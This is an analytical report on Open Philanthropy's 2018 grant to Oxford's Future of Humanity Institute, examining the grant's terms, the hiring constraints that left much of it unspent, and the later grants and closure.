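# Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: what it was for, what was spent and what it achieved

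## The institute, its funder and the faculty that housed it

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended up to £13.4 million over three years for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. It was the largest donation in the Faculty's history, but FHI never spent a large part of it. The university closed the institute less than six years later. How good the grant was depends partly on what FHI did with the money it used, and partly on who had the power to spend the rest.

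### FHI

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, founded FHI in 2005 with enough money for three years. The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million that year, its largest gift up to then. A small portion of the gift went to FHI, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's history in the magazine *Asterisk*, which discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy. The other long account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report. Anders Sandberg joined FHI in January 2006 and warns readers that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. Both histories rest mostly on FHI's side of the story. The Faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a short general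 statement.

FHI mainly studied existential risk, meaning the ways humanity could go extinct early or lose its long-term potential. Artificial intelligence became the largest part of this work. Some researchers studied how to keep very capable AI systems under control, and from 2017 a separate team, the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), studied how societies should manage the development and use of such systems. The biosecurity team worked on natural and engineered pathogens, and worried most about techniques that would let many more people make dangerous ones.

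Bostrom defined the fourth subject, macrostrategy, as the study of how humanity's long-term outcomes may connect to present-day actions. An early example is a paper he wrote in 2003, before FHI existed. He argued that if the universe could support vast numbers of worthwhile lives, every year's delay in settling it looks like an enormous loss. But extinction would forfeit all of those lives, so by the same reasoning survival matters more than speed. FHI's researchers called an idea like this, which can overturn a whole ranking of priorities, a "crucial consideration", and much of macrostrategy consisted of looking for more of them.

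The institute began with a director and three salaried researchers. Their first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg concedes that FHI did a fair amount of its early research to satisfy funders. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and five books. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. FHI's income rose substantially afterwards, and just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff.

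Bostrom wanted to take chances on unusual candidates, but Sandberg considers it practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. FHI therefore had to keep hiring to stay the same size. A hiring freeze that a department of permanent lecturers could withstand for years would shrink FHI quickly.

### Open Philanthropy

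Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), about a year before the large FHI grant. Most of the money it directs still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. It had directed more than $4 billion of their money by November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

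Open Philanthropy had an unusual public policy on risk. It was willing to back work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible success was big enough, and it expected a few "hits" to make up for many disappointments. In a 2016 essay it compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Each would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, and Open Philanthropy counted them as equally promising. The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, adds that multi-year grants can help organisations hire with confidence.

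Under this policy, Open Philanthropy expects most of its bets to fail, so if the FHI grant failed, making it was not necessarily a mistake. But the policy is about projects that people try without success. Money that an institute cannot spend is a different sort of failure, because nobody gets to try the project.

The same essay acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was close to the people it funded. Many Open Philanthropy staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and that shared ideas, people and a city with FHI. The essay acknowledged that this sometimes made it hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, and listed safeguards, including disclosure to decision-makers and a deliberate search for opposing views. From August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with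 grantees.

Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who investigated both the 2017 and the 2018 grants, had himself written for FHI. He co-wrote an FHI report on technological risk with Bostrom and others in 2014, and FHI's closing statement lists a 2015 paper of his among the institute's key works. He was therefore not an outsider, though this doesn't show that he judged badly. He knew FHI from close up, which is the kind of knowledge the essay recommends relying on.

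### The Faculty, and how a gift reaches an institute

Philosophy at Oxford is mainly a teaching subject. The Faculty of Philosophy has around 60 permanent full-time postholders, most of them also college fellows, according to its *About the Faculty*. Its *Current Vacancies* reports more than 1,400 undergraduates, all of whom combine philosophy with another subject, and about 150 graduate students. The university's submission to the 2021 national research assessment, *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, uses a wider count and reports more than 150 professional philosophers.

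FHI peaked at around 40 people, roughly two for every three permanent posts in its host department. That was very large for a guest institute, but it is hard to reconcile with Ough's claim that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it, at least on headcount. Many of FHI's people were not philosophers, and nearly all were on contracts that would soon need replacing or renewing.

FHI was a unit of the university. Its staff were university employees on Oxford's pay scales, and members of the Faculty from outside FHI sat on the panels that appointed its researchers. The university therefore received any money donated to FHI, and FHI could use it only through the university's procedures.

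Oxford's published rules for handling donations all date from after the 2018 agreement (the earliest is from June 2020), so they describe the general system, not the terms Open Philanthropy signed. A donation first goes through the university's Gift Registry into an account of the Oxford University Development Trust, according to the University of Oxford's *Accounting Guidance Notes*. If the donor has stated in writing that the money is for a sub-unit of a department, the university normally classes it as restricted. The department then charges salaries and other costs to a code for that gift, and must check that the spending fits both the donor's wishes and the funds available. Any money left at the end of the financial year carries over to the next.

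Under *Donations*, the University of Oxford finance division's current guidance, an institute whose grant arrives in stages can't spend money before the university receives it. Where a department manages a gift as a project, its budget is the amount received, not the amount pledged. A donation account also may not go into deficit, even if more money is on its way.

The guidance also distinguishes a gift from a research grant, in which the recipient takes on obligations under a sponsor's constraints. Once the university accepts a gift, the donor may keep no control over it, explicit or implicit. Open Philanthropy called its 2018 award a grant, as funders do, but the university announced it as a donation. If the university handled it as one, the funder's leverage lay almost entirely in money it had not yet paid. It could then have set conditions for the next instalment, but it could not have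 told the Faculty to use money already paid to fill a post.

In the 2023 version of its *Donor Charter*, the University of Oxford says it will keep donors informed about academic posts they have paid for, but reserves the right to nominate candidates and run the selection. It gives academic freedom as the reason, which is a good one, since few people would want a rich donor choosing professors. The university also says it will use a restricted gift for its original purpose and discuss alternatives with the donor if academic priorities change. It adds that a donor's wishes create no legally binding obligations.

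Restricting a grant protects an institute from having the money diverted to, say, a lectureship in ancient philosophy, but it gives the institute no power to make the spending happen. Even small sums could be slow to arrive. Sandberg says that getting one small grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails, after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI's administrators jokingly used this as a unit of effort called "the Oxford". This is a single case recalled by the aggrieved party, so it can't be treated as an average, but it shows that approval didn't give FHI immediate access to the money.

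### What FHI lived on before 2018

For its first decade, FHI was small and had a few funders. The sums below come from Sandberg, except those for the two Open Philanthropy grants, which come from Open Philanthropy's web pages.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the university's Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The Martin School's Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
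| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | by 2017 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, biosecurity post | 2016 | £88,922 |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | March 2017 | £1,620,452 |

Sandberg divides FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares add up to 100% without the research grants, so FHI's total income was higher. The Martin School's funding ended in 2015, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), and by 2017 most of FHI's money came from academic grants, which arrive irregularly and are hard to predict.

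That last description is from *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's explanation of its general-support grant. It put FHI's annual income and costs at around £1 million each. FHI had about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, enough for roughly four months of spending. The grant was to add £1 million to those reserves, so that FHI could make job offers without waiting for the result of a funding application, and the rest was to pay for junior staff. Open Philanthropy had already made a smaller grant in 2016 for FHI to hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity researcher.

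The 2018 grant was enormous by comparison. Spread evenly over three years, its ceiling came to nearly £4.5 million a year, when FHI had recently been spending £1 million a year. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* describes £6 million as an up-front commitment, which alone would have covered about six years at the 2017 rate. The ceiling was also about three times everything that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given FHI in its first eleven years. To spend the money on schedule, FHI had to grow fast. Since most of its costs were for staff, it had to make many appointments through a faculty that usually made few.

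As early as 2017, Open Philanthropy worried that extra money for FHI might do much less than a proportional amount of extra good. It thought that a substantial fraction of FHI's most valuable work was Bostrom's own, that his work already had funding, and that junior researchers got little supervision. It also considered FHI somewhat weak in machine learning and biotechnology and short of policy experience. But it knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions about advanced AI, and it hoped that new hires would fill the technical gaps. It did not say whether the Faculty could handle a larger FHI.

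Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy recommended a maximum award more than eight times as large. The 2017 page had ended with questions for follow-up, such as whom FHI had hired and what they had produced. The page for the later award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, is a few short paragraphs long and answers none of them. Open Philanthropy deliberately kept its internal case for a grant separate from the public write-up, so the missing answers are weaker evidence of carelessness than they appear. But outsiders cannot check whether and how the earlier doubts were resolved.

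### Chronology

- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to FHI, for the biosecurity post.
- **March 2017:** It gives £1.6 million in general support. GovAI starts the same year.
- **July 2018:** It recommends the grant of up to £13.4 million. Oxford's announcement follows by October.
- **2020:** The Faculty imposes a freeze on FHI's fundraising and hiring; Ough dates the stop on hiring to late in the year.
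- **2021:** GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent organisation. In August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for early-career researchers, resigns.
- **Late 2023:** The Faculty decides not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.
- **16 April 2024:** FHI closes.

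## What the grant was meant to buy

Open Philanthropy offered FHI a fixed sum at the start and a larger one that depended on whether FHI could hire. The public documents are fairly clear about what sort of people and research the money was for, but it is much harder to find out how many people FHI was supposed to hire or what would have counted as success.

### The terms

Open Philanthropy recommended the grant as "a series of awards" over three years, with a cap on the total, and made the uncommitted money conditional on "successful hiring". The University of Oxford also said that everything beyond the £6 million up front was contingent on hiring. About £7.3 million of the announced £13.3 million, or 55%, therefore depended on FHI appointing people.

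The announced figure is lower than the £13,428,434 on Open Philanthropy's grant page because the ceiling was later raised. Good Ventures' copy of the record, last updated in September 2019, gives a ceiling of £13,328,434, which rounds to the announced £13.3 million. Open Philanthropy revised its page again in December 2020 and January 2021, and the final figure is £100,000 higher. It gave no reason for the increase, which is less than 1% of the total and doesn't affect a verdict on the grant.

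The wording of the hiring condition is a bigger problem. In the version of the announcement on the Oxford Martin School's website, dated 10 October 2018, the University of Oxford described the further funds as "earmarked for the recruitment of staff", not as contingent on it. Earmarked money may be paid before anyone is recruited, whereas contingent money is paid only after some event, which none of the published documents defines. It could have been the Faculty's permission to advertise, a candidate's acceptance or the first day of work. The published documents also don't cover the case where FHI found good candidates and the Faculty would not appoint them.

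The "successful hiring" condition shows that Open Philanthropy didn't take FHI's growth for granted. The wording most naturally suggests a worry about finding good enough people, and nothing in the public terms suggests a worry about Oxford as FHI's host.

### The purposes

Open Philanthropy's grant page and Oxford's announcement overlap, but neither contains the whole plan. (The Future of Humanity Institute published nearly the same announcement on its own website.)

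| Purpose | Open Philanthropy's grant page | University of Oxford's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme | One of the largest pieces: money to recruit and hire | Costs covered until 2021 |
| Graduate students | Absent | Full funding for up to eight |
| Biosecurity | One of the largest pieces: keeping and attracting staff | New research and future research leaders |
| GovAI | One of the largest pieces: keeping and attracting staff | New research and future leaders in AI governance |
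| Technical AI safety | Only as part of "risks from advanced artificial intelligence" | New research and future research leaders |
| Macrostrategy | One of three fields of work | Absent under that name |

The Research Scholars Programme was the most concrete of these. FHI announced it on 29 June 2018, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, so recruitment was starting at about the time of the grant. *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, a call for applicants on the web forum LessWrong, includes a description by the programme's leader, Owen Cotton-Barratt. FHI would employ "a small number" of people to explore questions such as whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world within two decades. It would also mentor them to help them get better at judging what to work on.

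That kind of judgement is hard to measure. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, a description written for applicants in about 2021, scholars kept most of their time for their own projects, which did not have to be research. FHI welcomed people going into policy, grant-making or community-building. Counting papers would miss much of what the programme was for, and where the scholars went afterwards is probably a better test.

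*Senior Research Scholar*, a Future of Humanity Institute job description from early 2019, describes a 24-month contract at £32,236 to £36,609 a year, or roughly £64,000 to £73,000 in total basic pay. At the top rate, the £7.3 million that depended on hiring would cover basic pay for about 100 such contracts. The real number would have been much lower, since an employer also pays pension contributions and national insurance, and some of the posts were more senior. But even at double the cost per post, the money would have paid for about 50 two-year contracts, at an institute that peaked at around 40 people.

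FHI seems to have had no trouble attracting applicants. *EA Newsletter August 7, 2018* reported that FHI had received an "overwhelming number" of excellent applications for the Research Scholars Programme. FHI was also looking for project managers for the programme and for GovAI. The newsletter is friendly to FHI and the applications were for early-career posts, so the report doesn't show that senior specialists were easy to find.

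The scholarships should have been less exposed to hiring trouble, because students didn't have to become employees of the Faculty. Under the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, up to eight students would begin a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in the 2019–20 academic year. They would get full funding, office space at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme. FHI would consider people from computer science, economics, international relations, mathematics, philosophy and public policy, among other subjects. Applicants first had to win a place in an Oxford department, and FHI then invited recommended candidates to apply for the money. A DPhil usually takes at least three years, though, so students who started in autumn 2019 would still be working on their theses when the three-year grant ran out.

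For biosecurity and GovAI, Open Philanthropy wanted FHI to "retain and attract talent", so some of the money was for existing staff. Keeping a researcher for two more years would be a real result of the grant, even though it wouldn't add a name to the staff list. Including retention also makes the hiring condition less clear, because it isn't obvious that renewing a contract counts as a successful hire.

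GovAI had other backers. Its director, Allan Dafoe (2018), thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute alongside Open Philanthropy in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. Good Ventures also recorded a separate gift of £323,646 for research that Dafoe would lead at FHI on the global politics of advanced AI. The 2018 grant therefore doesn't account for all of GovAI's growth.

The plans for technical AI safety and macrostrategy were the vaguest. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) defined AI safety as research into computer science techniques for building safer AI systems. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Oxford specified a sum, post or programme for either area. In spring 2019 the institute did advertise a two-year job managing its macrostrategy group, and the duties included helping to recruit researchers. It evidently meant to expand that group too,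 though the advertisement doesn't name the funder.

Beckstead, the programme officer, gave the broadest statement of purpose in Oxford's announcement. He hoped the money would expand FHI's work and give talented new people a way into the field. Someone who spent two years at FHI and then left for another organisation would still count towards the second hope, even after the institute had closed.

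### What the grant page leaves out

Open Philanthropy did not publish a target for the number of hires, a breakdown of the money by purpose, criteria for success or a case for making the grant. The phrase "largest pieces" is the only public clue to the breakdown. For the much smaller 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy had published a short budget and a case for making it.

These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the accounts. The grant's maximum of £13.4 million does not show how much Open Philanthropy expected FHI to need. Spending of £8 million would have been close to plan if it privately expected FHI to need £9 million, but a serious shortfall if it expected to pay the full amount. Without a budget for each part, we also cannot say how much a success in training should weigh against a disappointment in, say, macrostrategy.

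Oxford's announcement said that Open Philanthropy follows the results of its grants and publishes its findings. Open Philanthropy updated the sum on the FHI page five times between November 2018 and January 2021, but the page has no account of results.

One likely reason is that Open Philanthropy had little capacity to evaluate its grants. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported in an annual review, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, that the organisation was only starting to build a function for evaluating its impact. The criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare teams had reviewed their own past grants internally, but he mentioned no such review for AI or biosecurity. The biosecurity programme was waiting for a new programme officer, and Beckstead was leading a new project to examine the debatable beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities. Someone may still have been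 monitoring FHI, but the people best placed to do so were either busy with other work or had not yet started.

Karnofsky also left FHI out of his highlights for 2018, and the AI grant he picked out was a larger one to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The FHI grant was the biggest donation in the Faculty's history, but it was fairly ordinary for Open Philanthropy, which recommended well over $100 million of grants that year.

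### The reasoning of 2017

Open Philanthropy published its fullest case for funding FHI in March 2017. That write-up was for the earlier, smaller grant, before GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme existed. Open Philanthropy may have had better reasons by the time it made the 2018 grant.

Still, there are reasons to use the 2017 write-up. Good Ventures described the 2018 awards as a renewal of earlier support. When Open Philanthropy later made separate grants for more research scholars, and then for DPhil positions, it wrote each time that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups. The 2018 page lists no pros and cons, so these remarks presumably refer to 2017.

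According to Open Philanthropy, Beckstead thought Bostrom was a particularly original thinker. He considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. A key hope for the 2017 grant was that it would let Bostrom produce more such work. Beckstead was also impressed by the researchers' breadth and philosophical sophistication. He saw their alignment with the values of effective altruism as a strength, though readers outside that movement may not. FHI's technical collaboration with Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, was another point in its favour.

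Beckstead also saw FHI as a "shovel-ready" opportunity, meaning it could use money immediately. This was reasonable in 2017, when only about £620,000 of the grant was for junior staff and the rest was for reserves. FHI was visibly expanding and had secured 50% more office space by the middle of that year. But the fact that an institute can use £620,000 is weak evidence that it could use twenty times as much.

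Open Philanthropy weighed these strengths against four reservations, about thin supervision, dependence on Bostrom, policy experience and technical skill. It thought the dependence on Bostrom might make the impact of more money "scale strongly sublinearly".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose FHI does 100 units of good a year on £1 million, 60 of them from Bostrom, whose salary is small enough to ignore. FHI then spends another £1 million a year, all on new staff. If they are as productive as the existing staff other than Bostrom, they add 40 units, raising the total to 140 rather than doubling it. If a shortage of guidance makes them half as productive, they add 20, so doubling the budget increases the good done by only a fifth.

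This alone was not a reason to refuse FHI the money. In the example, the second £1 million is still well spent unless another group could do more than 20 units of good with it, and Open Philanthropy knew of no comparable group.

The 2018 package seems to address several of these doubts, although Open Philanthropy never presented it that way. If the director's attention was the bottleneck, it made sense to fund teams led by other people, and Cotton-Barratt led the scholars while Dafoe directed GovAI. The scholars were to get the mentorship that FHI's junior researchers had lacked, and by about 2021 each had a personal adviser whom they met every fortnight. More staff in GovAI and biosecurity would also bring in more knowledge of policy. The remedy for the weakness in machine learning was the least specific, since technical AI safety was only mentioned among the fields that would benefit.

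Four of the six follow-up questions in the 2017 write-up apply to the 2018 grant with little change. They cover the new hires and their output, FHI's most important research, its collaborations with AI companies and its success in winning other grants. The other two, about Millett's output and the usefulness of the larger reserves, concern only the earlier funding.

### A checklist for judging the grant

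The tests based on the 2018 documents should count most. Nobody promised in 2018 to meet the tests inferred from 2017, so failing them is weaker evidence against the grant.

| Question | Basis |
|---|---|
| Did FHI make enough appointments to use the money that depended on hiring? | 2018 documents |
| Did the Research Scholars Programme run until 2021 and help its scholars into valuable work? | 2018 documents |
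| Did FHI fully fund something close to eight DPhil students? | 2018 documents |
| Did FHI keep its biosecurity and GovAI staff and add to them? | 2018 documents |
| Did FHI produce important new research in AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and macrostrategy? | Fields from the 2018 documents; the stress on importance inferred from 2017 |
| Did new researchers get enough guidance to do valuable work that did not depend on Bostrom? | Inferred from 2017 |
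| Did FHI get stronger in machine learning, biotechnology and policy, keep working with AI companies and win money from other funders? | Inferred from 2017 |

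## How much was committed and how much was left unspent

Most descriptions of the grant, including Sandberg's, give its size as £13.3 million, but that was the announced maximum. Open Philanthropy committed part of it, paid Oxford some or all of that part, and FHI spent some of what Oxford had received. Open Philanthropy kept the money it never committed, but any unspent money it had already paid was in the university's accounts.

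### What Open Philanthropy committed

The two versions of the grant record also differ on the commitments. Good Ventures recorded $12,066,809.93 as of September 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* listed $12,250,810 in January 2021, and that figure was still on the funder's website in 2025.

Open Philanthropy committed roughly 70% of the ceiling. Both records give the ceiling in pounds and the commitments in dollars, so comparing the figures without converting them wrongly gives a share of about 91%.

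An exact conversion is impossible, because Open Philanthropy gave the dollar value "at the time of conversion" without the rate, and it may have converted several awards on different dates. But it published some of its other Oxford grants in both currencies, and these give a reasonable range of rates. The lowest is about $1.22 to the pound, from a May 2020 grant to FHI. The highest is about $1.39, from a June 2021 grant to another Oxford research centre, listed in Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2021)*. The rate for FHI's first grant, in 2016, was $1.30.

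| Dollars to the pound | Committed by January 2021 | Share of the ceiling | Never committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.22 | £10.0 million | 75% | £3.4 million |
| $1.30 | £9.4 million | 70% | £4.0 million |
| $1.39 | £8.8 million | 65% | £4.6 million |

The bottom row is probably too low, because its exchange rate dates from five months after the last recorded commitment. Open Philanthropy committed roughly £9 to £10 million and left about £4 million uncommitted.

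The committed money includes the £6 million up-front sum. Subtracting that sum leaves £2.8 to £4.0 million that Open Philanthropy committed out of the £7.4 million that depended on hiring, or between 38% and 54%. The first item on the checklist was whether FHI made enough appointments to use all of the £7.4 million, and it did not.

By September 2019, fourteen months into the grant, Open Philanthropy had made nearly all its commitments. Over the next sixteen months the total rose by only $184,000, or 1.5%. Open Philanthropy also raised the ceiling by £100,000 in that period, and if it committed the extra money immediately, that accounts for $122,000 to $139,000 of the rise. The remainder, about £32,000 to £51,000, would pay one research scholar for a year.

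The freeze therefore can't fully explain the gap between the ceiling and the commitments. If FHI's hiring stopped late in 2020, as Ough reports, Open Philanthropy had by then recorded no new commitment for about a year. If the freeze began early in 2020, only a few months had passed since the last recorded commitment, and the grant had well over a year left, during which more hiring might have brought in more money.

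Commitments had levelled off by September 2019, before the freeze, so the freeze alone doesn't easily explain the missing £4 million. But the flat total doesn't prove that FHI had stopped hiring by then. Open Philanthropy could have already committed enough to pay for the next year's appointments, and its separate grants for scholars and students in 2020 may have removed the need to draw on the old conditional money.

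### What Oxford received

Open Philanthropy's grant page does not list the amount paid. The best evidence is in the public tax returns of the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. US private foundations must file these returns each year, listing the grants they have paid and those they still owe.

Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists two payments to the University of Oxford: $2,382,185 for the Global Priorities Institute and $40,000 for developing attribution tools. Neither entry mentions FHI. The list of grants approved for future payment, which totals about $134.7 million, has no entry for Oxford.

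An unpaid commitment would normally be on that list. In December 2022, for instance, Open Philanthropy recommended £1.5 million to Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that ran several effective altruism projects, for an Oxford office that FHI shared with other organisations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*. The tax return lists $1,402,854 paid to this charity for office space and another $457,503 still to pay. These total about $1.86 million, close to the $1.84 million that Good Ventures recorded, so they are almost certainly both parts of that grant.

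By the middle of 2023, the foundation apparently owed FHI nothing. It had most likely paid everything it committed, but a cancelled instalment would also have disappeared from the list. Some of the money may have come from a source that this return doesn't cover, since Oxford Martin School (2018) named both Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Project as donors.

Good Ventures Foundation's tax returns for July 2018 to June 2022 should show how much it paid under the grant, since a foundation has to list its payments by recipient. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page has an entry for each of those years. The yearly totals aren't enough to work out the FHI payments, which would be a small part of the roughly $106 million the foundation disbursed in the year to June 2019.

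### How much FHI spent

The claim that FHI could not use all the money comes from Sandberg, who gives no figure. He writes that "a large part of this grant would remain unspent", just after describing the grant as £13.3 million. If he was measuring against that total, he might mostly have meant the £4 million or so that Open Philanthropy never committed. If he meant money that Oxford had already received, then the university also held a large unspent balance.

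The reasons he gives, the Faculty's limited capacity to hire and then the freeze, fit both readings. His sentence shows that FHI spent much less than the headline figure, but it doesn't establish how much unspent money Oxford still held.

Staff numbers give a rough estimate of FHI's spending. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, and Sandberg's floor plan indicates that the office was fullest in October 2019. The average over the grant's three years was probably between 30 and 40. In early 2019 FHI advertised posts for research scholars at up to £36,609 a year. Assuming that the employer's pension and national insurance contributions added 30%, each post would have cost up to about £48,000 a year. Many staff were more senior, so the low estimate uses £50,000 per person. The high estimate uses £75,000 to allow for better-paid staff, travel and equipment.

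Other funders paid some of these costs. FHI's budget was about £1 million a year before the grant, and it also had money from Open Philanthropy's 2017 award. The low estimate assumes that other income continued to cover £1 million a year, and the high estimate assumes it covered half that. Both include £0.7 million for the DPhil scholarships, roughly what Open Philanthropy later gave for another set of DPhil positions.

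| Estimate for July 2018 to June 2021 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of staff | 30 | 40 |
| Cost per person per year | £50,000 | £75,000 |
| Staff costs over three years | £4.5 million | £9.0 million |
| Minus costs paid from other income | £3.0 million | £1.5 million |
| Plus DPhil scholarships | £0.7 million | £0.7 million |
| **Spent from the 2018 grant** | **£2.2 million** | **£8.2 million** |

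On these assumptions, FHI used between £2.2 million and £8.2 million of a £13.4 million ceiling, leaving between 39% and 84% unused. "A large part" is a fair description of the unused share even at the high end of spending.

The range for committed money is much less informative. If Oxford received everything that Open Philanthropy committed, the unspent balance was between £0.6 million and £7.8 million. The midpoint is about £4 million, but I would not rely on it.

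The estimate also stops in June 2021, but FHI could have kept spending the money until it closed. Every ten people it paid from the grant for another year would add £500,000 to £750,000 to the total spent.

In an April 2024 online discussion of Sandberg's report, an anonymous commenter wrote that FHI had "at least ~£10m sitting in the bank in 2020" and argued that a freeze on fundraising therefore need not have forced the institute to close.

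The commenter's £10 million figure is not independent evidence, because the only support the commenter offered was Sandberg's sentence about the unspent part, which does not contain that number. The figure is also about as large as Open Philanthropy's entire commitment. For £10 million of the 2018 grant to be left in 2020, Oxford would have had to receive the whole commitment, and FHI would have had to spend almost none of it during the two years when the institute was at its largest.

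On the low estimate, FHI had spent about £1.5 million of the grant by mid-2020, leaving at most £8.5 million. FHI had other money too, including earlier reserves and a new grant for scholars, so it could just about have had £10 million across all its accounts. But that requires both the lowest spending estimate and the most favourable exchange rate. The commenter's broader point would hold with much less, since £4 million would also have kept FHI going for some time.

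### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, worth about $20.4 million in total, and the 2018 grant makes up 60% of that. Five came after it and add up to $6.1 million, or roughly £4.4 to £5.0 million. Two further awards paid for offices that FHI shared.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Recipient or route |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | New DPhil positions | $939,263 | FHI |
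| February 2020 | New shared office | $776,271 | University of Oxford and Centre for Effective Altruism |
| May 2020 | Hiring future research scholars | £1,298,023 ($1,586,224) | FHI |
| 2021 | Programmes for early-career researchers, over two years | $3,121,861 | FHI, via the University of Oxford |
| August 2021 | Survey of economists about future growth | $30,000 | FHI |
| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 | FHI, via Effective Ventures Foundation UK |
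| December 2022 | Shared office space | £1,500,000 (about $1,835,390) | Effective Ventures Foundation UK |

Longterm Wiki's database, which copies grant records, is the source for the month of the administration grant (*Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support*), the date of the survey grant (*Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey*) and the details of the first office award (*University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations*).

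FHI received another $6 million from two grants in 2020, before it had spent the money it already had. The simplest explanation is that nobody yet knew there would be a large surplus. FHI was close to its peak size, and much of the money in its accounts may have been set aside for contracts it had already signed.

Earmarking is another possible reason. The 2018 package covered the Research Scholars Programme only until 2021 and paid for no more than eight DPhil students. A scholar who started a two-year contract in autumn 2020 would still be at FHI in 2022. The May 2020 money was for "future scholars" and the February money was for "new" DPhil positions, so both are consistent with extending the programmes beyond the 2018 package. If the rest of the 2018 money was for biosecurity or GovAI posts, FHI could not simply have moved it to students.

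But earmarking is only part of the explanation, because in May 2020 Open Philanthropy still had £3.5 to £4.7 million under the 2018 ceiling that it had not committed. Funding for scholars was one of the largest parts of that package. Open Philanthropy was free to change its plans for the uncommitted money, but it chose to make new grants instead.

How Open Philanthropy made its decisions may have contributed. Beckstead investigated the 2018 grant. The later grants for students and scholars came from a different body, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* and *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. The committee reviewed FHI's proposals and set the amounts by combining its members' judgments. It may have considered each proposal separately, without asking whether an older grant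 had money to spare. Neither page mentions the balance of the 2018 grant, so it isn't clear whether the committee took it into account.

The 2021 grant for early-career researchers is the hardest to explain. Good Ventures recorded it as going through the University of Oxford, which by then was supposedly not letting FHI raise funds or hire. Perhaps the Faculty made an exception for existing programmes, or FHI agreed the grant before the restrictions took full effect. Oxford may also never have received all of it. The grant was for two years and the foundation's return for 2022–23 has no payment to Oxford for FHI, but the foundation could have paid the full amount the year before.

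Open Philanthropy sent the $400,000 administration grant through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university. It gave no reason, but the charity could pay for help that FHI could not hire through the Faculty, even with a surplus in an Oxford account. The 2022 office grant is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy was deliberately avoiding the university, since several organisations shared the building and it made sense to pay a charity to provide the space.

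FHI also had its own charity outside Oxford, the Future of Humanity Foundation. The Charity Commission's entry describes it as an educational charity that exists partly to support FHI's work and can also fund other projects. It was another possible route for donations, though the entry doesn't connect it with the 2018 grant.

### What happened to the balance

Sandberg does not report how much money was left unspent when FHI closed or who kept it. Open Philanthropy's grant page still showed the full commitment in 2025, with no note of a refund or a change of purpose.

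Between July 2022 and June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation got back $2,202,899 of grants it had paid in earlier years, according to its tax return. That is £1.6 to £1.8 million at the exchange rates used above. The return doesn't list the grantees that sent money back, so Oxford could have returned some, all or none of it.

FHI closed in April 2024, so any final settlement would probably appear in a later return. Even there, a refund from Oxford could be included in a single total for all grantees and not listed separately.

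The same return lists how much some other recipients had spent of their grants, such as a Nairobi research organisation that had spent $85,297 of a $472,016 grant for a malaria vaccine trial. The foundation has to monitor and report spending by grantees that don't count as public charities under US tax law. It classed Oxford as a public charity, so the return contains no figure for what FHI spent.

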